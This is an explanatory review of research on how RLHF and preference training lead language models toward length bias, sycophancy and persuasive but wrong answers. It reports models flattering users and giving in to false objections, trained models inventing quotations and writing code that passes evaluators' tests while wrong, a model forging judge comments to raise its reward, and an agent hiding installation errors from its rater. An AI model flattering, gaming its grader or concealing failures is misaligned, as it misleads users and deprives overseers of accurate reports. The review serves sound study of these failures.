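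The reward models trained on these datasets relied on length much more heavily. When a model wrote eight answers to the same question, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that length is an easy pattern to learn from data that are otherwise hard to predict. The WebGPT reward model agreed with raters on only 61.5% of new comparisons. When the researchers balanced the training data so that long answers no longer won more often, agreement fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

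They also measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from length. On WebGPT, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the increase in reward remained. They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen length. Language models standing in for human raters preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. These simulated raters may have been biased towards length themselves, so the result casts doubt on the evaluation as well as the training.

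In a more recent study, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. The researchers had used the old ratings to train two versions of a Llama model with DPO, one that learned from everyone's ratings together and one that also adapted to each individual. Participants then talked to both versions, the original model and a model that received a description of the user, without knowing which was which.

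Participants preferred the fine-tuned models, which also wrote longer answers. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model, even though the answers in the training data came from models instructed to stay under 50 words. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a reply being chosen, which would mean a 61% to 39% split between two replies that differed only by that length. At that rate, the 49-character difference would raise the odds by about 25%. The model trained on pooled ratings had 31% higher odds of being chosen than the original, so length could account for most of its advantage on the first reply. The individually adapted model had 46% higher odds, and part of its advantage remained after the researchers controlled for length.

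Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations on several traits from 1 to 10. With length held constant, each extra point for specificity (concrete advice instead of platitudes) was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher out of 100. An extra point for sycophancy was associated with a 2.25-point increase, and one for acting like a friend with a 1.11-point increase. Fine-tuning had increased all three traits by about half a point. People thus rewarded a useful quality, specificity, more than flattery, but they rewarded both. The traits did not include accuracy, and specific advice can be wrong.

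### When the user is right

If people usually say true things, a preference for answers that agree with them may mostly be a preference for accuracy rather than sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta by grading the user's claims as well as the answers. In one example, a landlord has ignored black mould for months, and the tenant, whose daughter fell ill, plans to post bad reviews from several accounts. A good reply sympathises but objects to the fake reviews.

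A language model labelled each claim with a category such as valid, invalid or contested, then placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The study applied this method to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask their own questions and compare two answers, usually from different models. For Community Alignment, researchers recruited annotators in five countries to capture diverse values.

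In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more validating one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%. In the rest, the two answers were equally validating. The main measure is the difference between the first two rates, which here is 10.6 percentage points.

| Comparisons included | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
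| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Valid claims, user open to criticism | +13.9 | +13.4 | +3.2 |
| Invalid claims, user open to criticism | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |

The overall gaps are positive but fairly small, and agreement was often warranted. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only unwarranted agreement, preferred answers were more likely than rejected ones to show it by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These results weaken the simple explanation that human ratings teach models to flatter because people prefer agreement.

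However, it does not show that raters follow the truth. If raters cared only about accuracy, they would prefer validation of valid claims and clearly reject validation of invalid ones, so the gap would change from positive to negative. If they cared only about agreement, the gap would stay the same. Among users who seemed open to criticism, the gap in Chatbot Arena went from +13.4 to −3.5. In HH-RLHF it only halved, and in Community Alignment it stayed slightly positive. The HH-RLHF result fits Sharma and colleagues' finding, in the same dataset, that raters reward both agreement and truthfulness.

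The largest gap was for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where preferred answers were 23.4 points more validating. Voters there judge replies to their own messages and, like users who press thumbs-up, may have a stake in being told they are right. But the answers usually come from different models, so the more validating answer may also have been better in other ways.

All these figures depend on automated grading. Two other language models used as graders also produced positive overall gaps in every dataset. But their judgments often differed on which answer in a pair was more validating, with chance-corrected agreement of only 0.29 to 0.41, so small differences between the subgroups mean little.

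### Agreement without human raters

Sycophancy can also come from sources other than human ratings. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, with an LLM judge supplying the reward. They had Claude write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony favoured not correcting users, even when they had the facts wrong. For each value, a second set of instructions rewarded the opposite.

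After training, models rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposite. Rewarding the value led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. But the team had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random gave mixed results.

In a third experiment, researchers gave 14 existing models nearly 3,300 messages written to invite sycophantic agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of some other person made little difference. The users were artificial and their profiles unusually clear, so the effect in real conversations is probably smaller. Still, a model's tendency to agree can vary considerably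 with the information it has about the user, even without further training.

### Which raters and which questions

Raters differ in what they reward. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several preference datasets and found that raters in most of them preferred polite answers, but votes from a public chatbot arena showed no such preference. Preferences also varied within one dataset, Community Alignment. Its annotators overall showed almost no preference for validation, but for invalid factual claims, the American annotators preferred the more validating answer by 10.1 points, based on 375 comparisons. For contested claims that users made about themselves, the same American annotators preferred the less validating answer by 14.2 points.

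The way raters are asked to judge answers also affects what they reward. Hosking and colleagues asked some raters to check an answer for specific errors before giving it an overall score. Their scores followed the errors more closely than the scores of raters who were free to choose their own criteria. Accuracy can therefore count for more when raters have just looked for mistakes, although they can still only penalise the ones they find.

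The type of question probably also affects what people reward. Singhal and colleagues found that 53% of the gain in reward on Stack Exchange questions remained after controlling for length, compared with 2% on WebGPT. Readers of a technical answer can often try it out, which may make their votes more informative. But the Stack Exchange answers were already near the maximum length when training began, so added length could contribute less to the gain.

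Accuracy affects ratings, probably most when raters know the subject or can easily test the answer. It affects them least when an answer is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar subject. Even raters who could use a search engine missed most of these errors. On moral and personal questions, ratings depend heavily on who is judging, and people who rate replies to their own messages may be the most inclined to reward agreement.

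## How does a small bias in the ratings grow during training?

Raters prefer agreement only slightly, by about 56% to 44% on Sharma and colleagues' estimates, but training a model on this preference can have a large effect. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. They first take the reward model as given and derive which way training moves the language model's answers, then trace the reward model's bias back to the raters.

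### How training reweights the original answers

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds, "I think the answer is yes." It doesn't, but the starting model sometimes agrees anyway. RLHF trades reward against distance from that starting model, and for any one question the best possible trade-off has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(βr) / Z

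Here r is the answer's reward, and Z is the average of exp(βr) over the original answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues use β for optimisation pressure, so their β is 1 divided by the penalty weight in the RLHF objective. A penalty weight of 0.1 gives a β of 10.

The ideal trained model gives the same answers as before in different proportions. If one answer scores a point more than another, training makes it e^β times likelier relative to the other, or 2.7 times at β = 1. For any feature of an answer, it follows that:

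change in the feature's average = cov(feature, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers, so a feature becomes more common if it tends to appear in answers with high rewards, as in the 16-answer example.

For agreement with a false belief, which an answer either shows or doesn't, the formula becomes:

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of original answers that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers. Say the model agrees 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score 1 while corrections score 0. At β = 1, m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.34. The change is 0.16 × 1.72 / 1.34, or 0.20, so agreement doubles to 40%.

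| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |

Moderate pressure has little effect on a model that almost always corrects the user, because the factor p(1 − p) is small when agreement is rare. It is 0.25 when the model is evenly split, 0.16 at 20% agreement and only 0.01 at 1%. Training can only promote answers that the model already gives, and a confident model rarely gives a sycophantic one. Stronger pressure weakens this protection. The odds of agreement are multiplied by the same amount in every row, and at β = 4 even the confident model agrees about a third of the time.

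Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, but only the ranking of the answers matters, not the size of the gaps between their scores. If every agreeing answer outranks every correction, the selected answer agrees whenever at least one of the N candidates does. If the model agrees in 20% of its individual answers, the selected answer agrees 59% of the time with 4 candidates and 97% with 16. If the model agrees in only 1%, the figures are 4% and 15%.

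### Average rewards and extreme ones

Under weak pressure, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the direction of change depends only on average rewards. The model agrees with a false belief more often if agreeing answers get higher rewards on average than correcting ones, and less often if they get lower rewards. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean reward gap.

Under strong pressure, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh the average. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement rises at first, until rare, high-scoring corrections reverse the trend. Agreement can also fall first and then rise. Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing answers usually score 0 but one in a hundred is charming enough to score 5. Corrections therefore score higher on average. If the model starts at 20% agreement, the rate falls to 14% at β = 0.5,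 then climbs to 19% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2. A developer who checked for sycophancy early in such a training run would conclude that training was reducing it.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

A rater's choice between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, doesn't directly show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. To explain why a reward model would score agreement higher, Shapira and colleagues therefore look at mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each kind. For each mixed pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, ln(P / (1 − P)), and average these over all such pairs.

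If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. The mixed-pair statistic therefore equals the mean reward gap. If it is positive, weak optimisation will increase agreement with the false belief.

The average log-odds can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, which gives log-odds of +0.41. The tenth is grovelling and wins only 1% of the time, with log-odds of −4.60. Raters then prefer the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement. Stronger optimisation increases it. At β = 1, training nearly eliminates the grovelling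 answers and favours the other agreeing ones, and agreement rises from 20% to about 25%.

By the same arithmetic, a choice probability of 56% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24. If agreeing answers received that much more reward than corrections, a pressure of 10 would raise agreement from 20% to 74%. That overstates the likely effect, because Sharma and colleagues' 56% applies to answers that are equally truthful, and raters also favor corrections for being more truthful. But if the two effects nearly cancelled and raters preferred agreement by 51 to 49, agreement would still rise to 27%, whereas a 49 to 51 preference would lower it to 14%. Whether training makes the model more or less sycophantic can therefore depend on a margin that would be hard to detect in a survey of raters.

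Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. People may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers and inconsistent preferences, in which the mixed-pair statistic is +0.32 but the best-fitting rewards have a gap of −0.07. They also prove that a large enough statistic guarantees a positive gap. For example, if all the true and predicted choice probabilities on mixed pairs are between 10% and 90%, an average prediction error of one percentage point can lower the gap by at most 0.11.

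### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They used prompts from SycophancyEval, a public test set that Sharma and colleagues compiled from trivia and other benchmarks. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons.

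Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrective answers scored higher on average on most prompts, so the theory predicts that mild optimisation will make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

The researchers next split the prompts by whether this gap was positive or negative and applied best-of-N sampling to a separate model that had been through SFT but not RLHF. As N increased, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on those with a negative one. Part of this result is almost automatic, because a reward model that prefers agreement will tend to select it. The result is still informative because the gap, measured on answers that one model was instructed to write, predicted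 the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers.

They also compared the same SFT model before and after RLHF, and it was more sycophantic after RLHF over the full set of prompts. Sycophancy can rise overall even if most prompts have a negative gap. Where a model already corrects the user nearly every time, training has little sycophancy left to remove, so the decreases may be smaller than the increases elsewhere. Comparing one pair of models cannot establish that this explains the rise.

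The 30% to 40% figure is uncertain. The two instructions probably changed more than agreement, since supportive answers may also sound warmer or more assured, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also test sycophancy poorly. For example, one asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue, so agreeing with the user does not mean endorsing a false belief. The reward models are also small compared with commercial systems.

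The theory describes an ideal case in which the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, and training reaches the exact optimum for each question separately. Actual training adjusts one network for all questions at once and usually stops well before any optimum, so the percentages in the worked examples are not forecasts. Overoptimisation could also change the outcome.

In their experiment with LLM judges, Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed a bias growing during an actual training run. They compared how often models showed inappropriate agreement when rewarded for values such as supportiveness and when rewarded for the opposite. The gap was 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when training ended. It stayed small but grew with continued optimisation, as the theory would suggest.

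### People who rate answers to their own questions

Raters may favour answers that agree with a false belief because they want to be kind or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues expect shared beliefs to matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because the false belief in the prompt is then usually the rater's own. They conjecture, but did not test, that training on prompt writers' ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent people.

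Existing datasets do not settle the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the weakest preference for validation in Community Alignment, but its annotators sometimes rated replies to their own messages, so they were not purely independent raters. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, they rated answers to both the researchers' prompts and their own, and wrote every user message after the first in a conversation. The datasets also differ in their subjects, their instructions to raters and the models that wrote the answers.

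People seem to mark down an assistant that resists them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned about 400 people to different versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails they had written. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement. In a separate test with repeated pushback, it was accurate 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. Yet participants found it less respectful and less satisfying. Versions told to be agreeable did no better than the ordinary one, so participants appear to have penalised resistance more than they rewarded extra flattery. No independent raters judged the same conversations, so the study can't show whether taking part in a conversation affected how people rated it. To test this directly, the person who wrote each prompt and an outsider could compare the same two answers.

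### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

In Shapira and colleagues' account, the bias starts with raters who prefer agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues found that a model can become more sycophantic without any such preference in its training data (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). They studied OLMo 3 7B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and intermediate versions.

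Their test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, so ignorance cannot easily explain a later switch to a wrong answer. The user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and the researchers counted how often the model switched. OLMo 3 switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The final stage of training, on tasks with checkable answers, left the rate almost unchanged.

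Much of the DPO data was produced without raters. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the chosen answers and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote all the rejected ones, on the assumption that the larger model's answers would be better. The larger model also gave in to objections more often, 13.6% of the time compared with 0.6%. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave in more than a third of the time. When they swapped the chosen and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. The swap also cut accuracy on the full set of questions from 58% to 39%, partly because the model often failed to state an answer within the length limit.

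The trained model thus gave in far more often than either of the models it learned from. DPO trains the model on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, which was large in relative terms. When one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of how many times more likely the first model is than the second to write a given answer. A habit that is rare in the first model but much rarer in the second therefore gets a high reward. Blank and colleagues tested this with 15 pairs of models and found that the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

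They then searched the data for a more obvious cause. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with more than one user message, and 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact. None showed a model giving in to a mistaken objection. An LLM judge found that 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a premise, that answer was chosen 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true.

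These pairs appear to teach a model to correct false beliefs, and the mixed-pair statistic would probably be strongly negative. The reweighting formula can still hold, because it depends on the reward that training implies for answers to a user who objects. The data contain almost no conversations with such users, so that reward depends on how the model generalises from other pairs. But Shapira and colleagues' explanation of where the bias comes from does not fit this case, and removing biased raters would not have prevented the bias.

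Blank and colleagues also could not remove the effect by deleting suspicious examples. They measured how the two answers in each pair differed in the model's internal activity, then ranked the pairs by how closely that difference resembled the change DPO had produced. Deleting the top 60,000 pairs had little effect. The rate depended instead on the amount of data. With randomly chosen pairs from the two Qwen models, it was 14% after training on 10,000 pairs, 27% after 50,000 and 31% after 75,000. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset.

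Six other methods that contrast chosen with rejected answers raised the rate at least as much as DPO. Imitating the chosen answers alone raised it to 21%, less than half of DPO's increase. But contrasting answers does not always make a model more sycophantic. In Tülu 3 8B, another openly documented model, the rate fell from 11% to 7% after DPO. Its answer pairs came from a varied pool of models, and a GPT-4-class judge picked the better answer instead of one model always supplying it. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27%. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports scores consistent with these results, measured along a direction in a model's internal activity associated with sycophancy. Chosen answers scored slightly higher than rejected ones in OLMo 3's data, by 0.066, while in Tülu 3's data the two differed by only 0.001.

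Blank and colleagues trained only 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from two families, and tested them on multiple-choice questions that allowed no explanation. The results also depended heavily on how the user objected. When the user named a particular wrong option, as in "the answer is B", OLMo 3 gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. SFT had already made the rate that high, so preference training could hardly have raised it.

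## Does training on approval make models more convincing without making them more correct?

The gold-model experiments used a model in place of human raters, so they could not show whether training makes people accept more false answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models by RLHF on two tasks with known right answers, then asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training. The evaluators approved more answers after training, but hardly any more were correct. A later review of the code showed that in one of the tasks, the reward model was not given the text that the questions were about. The study is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first seemed, but it is still useful evidence about raters who cannot check what they rate.

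### Reading questions and programs

The reading task uses QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens each. In this version, each question has two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chooses one and argues for it. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, the model writes a Python program to solve a problem. The program counts as correct only if it passes every test for that problem, and there are 34 on average.

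Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of answers to QuALITY questions, and the general one on about 39,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated how evaluators check programs. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 if it did not. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

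The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. After training, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs. The freelancers had three minutes per answer, with the passage on the screen. Reading a whole passage takes about 15 minutes, so they only had time to search for the relevant part. Those judging programs had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. The judges didn't know which model had produced the work, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

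| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The second row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from the trained model failing on different questions. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

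Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes with the trained model, so the result did not depend on a few gullible people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that satisfaction and misleading language both rose after RLHF in experiments on the Marketplace benchmark.

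As a check, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with actual correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the models misled evaluators much less. On the reading task, this reward ignored the quality of the argument, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". The difference therefore came from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

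### Persuasive errors

Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the trained model did it more convincingly. One question was about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The original model defended the wrong answer with loose general reasoning, while the trained model defended it with what looked like quotations from the passage that included named researchers and sums in billions of dollars. The evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. In other cases the trained model quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so even an evaluator who looked them up could be misled.

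After training, the model also defended a single answer throughout its argument, and its logical errors were harder to find. Before training, it sometimes began by defending answer A and finished by defending B, and evaluators noticed. A reader with three minutes can catch a contradiction within an argument much more easily than a conflict between the argument and a long text.

Evaluators typically tried three to five tests on a program. The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all of them, although it had never seen those tests. The original model's incorrect programs usually failed the first one. In one case, the original model's program passed 58% of the full APPS tests and the trained model's program passed only 33%. The original model's program was clearly structured, and evaluators saw without running it that it missed a condition. They could not follow the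 tangled logic of the trained model's program, so they wrote three tests, and it passed them all. In general, the trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching.

The trained model's programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The original model's program looked up the banknotes of the previous two customers, which fails when there are no previous customers, and evaluators caught the mistake immediately. The trained model's program avoided it and passed five tests, but was still wrong.

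Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the incorrect programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a method that had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. On the model trained by RLHF, the method did little better than guessing. A sleeper agent may have an internal switch between good and bad code, but a model that cannot detect its own errors would have no such switch, so this failure does not show that the RLHF model was hiding anything.

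### The missing story

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the original study, and at first they reproduced its training result for the reading task with the general reward model, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, and the model from before RLHF already answered B 88.5% of the time. These answer patterns made them suspicious, so they went through the code.

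Chandna and colleagues found that the model being trained saw only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge because it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

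The reward model scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, without the story. The task-specific reward model had also been trained on examples without the story. Such a reward model can learn which arguments sound like correct ones, but it can't detect an invented quotation. For most questions, the model in training could not work out the answer and the reward model could not have recognised it, so making its guesses more persuasive was nearly the only way for the model to raise its score. Accuracy with the general reward model was about 52% before training and 50% after, which is no better than guessing between two options.

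Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with three changes:

- They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts.
- They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model.
- They rewrote the prompts, so that the model reasoned before answering and the reward model distrusted any quotation not marked as matching the story.

Accuracy now rose from about 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. The reward hacking, defined here as reward rising while accuracy falls, had disappeared.

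The researchers also ran a version with the new model and prompts but without the full stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the gain in the main rerun. But accuracy no longer fell, so the earlier decline must have depended partly on the older model or the original prompts. The researchers did not separate the effects of the two. Their narrow definition of reward hacking also excludes cases where approval rises while accuracy stays flat, which is the pattern Wen and colleagues had reported in people's judgements.

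### What the rerun left open

Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and the researchers had a small academic budget. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining errors would fool evaluators more or less often than before. They also did not rerun the reading task with the task-specific reward model, although they expect the same flaws to matter there.

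Chandna and colleagues also did not retrain the programming model, but they found milder problems in its setup. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. That could explain some of the tangled programs without any pressure to mislead, though they say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of the effect in programming. They accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They object to treating this experiment as a measure of how often that happens in a standard RLHF pipeline.

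The original authors replied that they had deliberately used flawed reward models to simulate flawed supervision. They said they withheld the story because a person with little time cannot check every answer against a long article. They had not instructed the models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or rewarded deception directly, so they still regard the effect on human evaluators as unintended. They added that common training software shortens texts this way, and that although the leading companies may be able to afford long inputs, many others cannot.

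This defence is stronger for the reward model than for the model in training. People do rate summaries of documents they have not opened, and a reward model without the document imitates them reasonably well. However, earlier studies that withheld the text from judges gave them other help, such as an opposing argument or a tool that verified quotations. Hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer is harder to justify, because it removes the honest way to earn approval and because a developer who wants correct answers would normally supply the text.

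The human results still describe how these models affected these evaluators. The model was trained against a reward model that did not have the passage, but its arguments also persuaded people who had the passage and little time to check it. In the one setup that Chandna and colleagues reran, training raised accuracy once both the model and the reward model had the full story, but no people judged the resulting arguments. Of the three claims of slower improvement, decline and concealment, the original study supports slower improvement when raters are poorly informed. It gives little support to decline, since accuracy was nearly flat.

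### A judge who sees the whole problem

Access to the material may not be enough if the judge lacks the skill to use it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw the full problem and written solution, and gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy. This setup was their baseline for testing debate, in which the same model also learns to criticise solutions and the judge reads the criticism before deciding.

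Accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of about 73% and then fell as training continued, while the reward kept climbing. When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy peaked at about 77%. The gold-model experiments showed the same rise and fall, but they measured a simulated rater's score, whereas this experiment measured actual correctness. The fall in accuracy is also evidence for the second claim, that answers become less true, although it came only after an initial improvement.

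The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and the model in training soon overtook it. The model began to use an authoritative tone, skip steps and call problems flawed. It also inserted comments written as if by the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the decline came sooner.

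The problem got worse when the judge saw two solutions side by side, as in ordinary preference ratings. The judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and the model exploited this faster. The judge was a language model, and few human raters would be fooled by a comment forged in their own name, so these tricks may not work on people. The experiment does show that approval and accuracy can separate even when the judge is not missing a text.

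### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives a mathematical analysis of the case where raters lack information. In its model, the rater sees only partial evidence of what an AI agent did, such as a log file, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the result by its average value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the rating as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore favours the behaviour with the highest apparent value, which may not have the highest true value.

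For any behaviour, the two are related by

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

Overestimation is the average amount by which the rater values outcomes too highly, counting zero for outcomes that the rater values correctly or too low. Underestimation is the same thing in the other direction. Lang and colleagues use these two quantities to define two failures, both relative to the behaviour that is truly best:

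- In *deceptive inflation*, the rater overestimates the agent's results more, and the agent's behaviour looks better as a result.
- In *overjustification*, the rater underestimates the results less, but their true value is lower, because the agent has given up something useful to make a good impression. For example, a doctoral student might spend a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leave no time to plan the next step.

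They prove that if the best-looking behaviour is not truly the best, and the truly best behaviour is not the best-looking, then RLHF produces at least one of these failures. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the difference between them grows. Since that difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, either overestimation must have risen or underestimation must have fallen. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence.

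The main example is an agent that installs software. It first installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off, so that the log still shows a success but not a failure. A hidden failure loses another point because the user dislikes it.

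A log that shows only the driver is therefore ambiguous. Either the agent stopped there, which is worth 1, or it hid a failure, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. Suppose the installation works half the time, and the rater thinks the two explanations are equally likely. The rater then values the ambiguous log at −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure. Hiding errors has a true value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but an apparent value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5.

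| Agent's choice after installing the driver | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best choice is to install CUDA and log any errors, but RLHF trains the agent to hide them, which is called deceptive inflation. Although the rater is already fairly suspicious, RLHF still favors hiding errors unless the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than five-sixths likely.

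A more suspicious rater does not always help. In the second case the installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop after the driver. But the rater is now 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure, so stopping looks like the worst option. RLHF then teaches the agent to attempt the installation with full logging, even though its true score is 3.5 points lower than that of stopping. This is overjustification, in which the agent accepts a probable failure because a visible failure looks better to the rater than a suspiciously short log.

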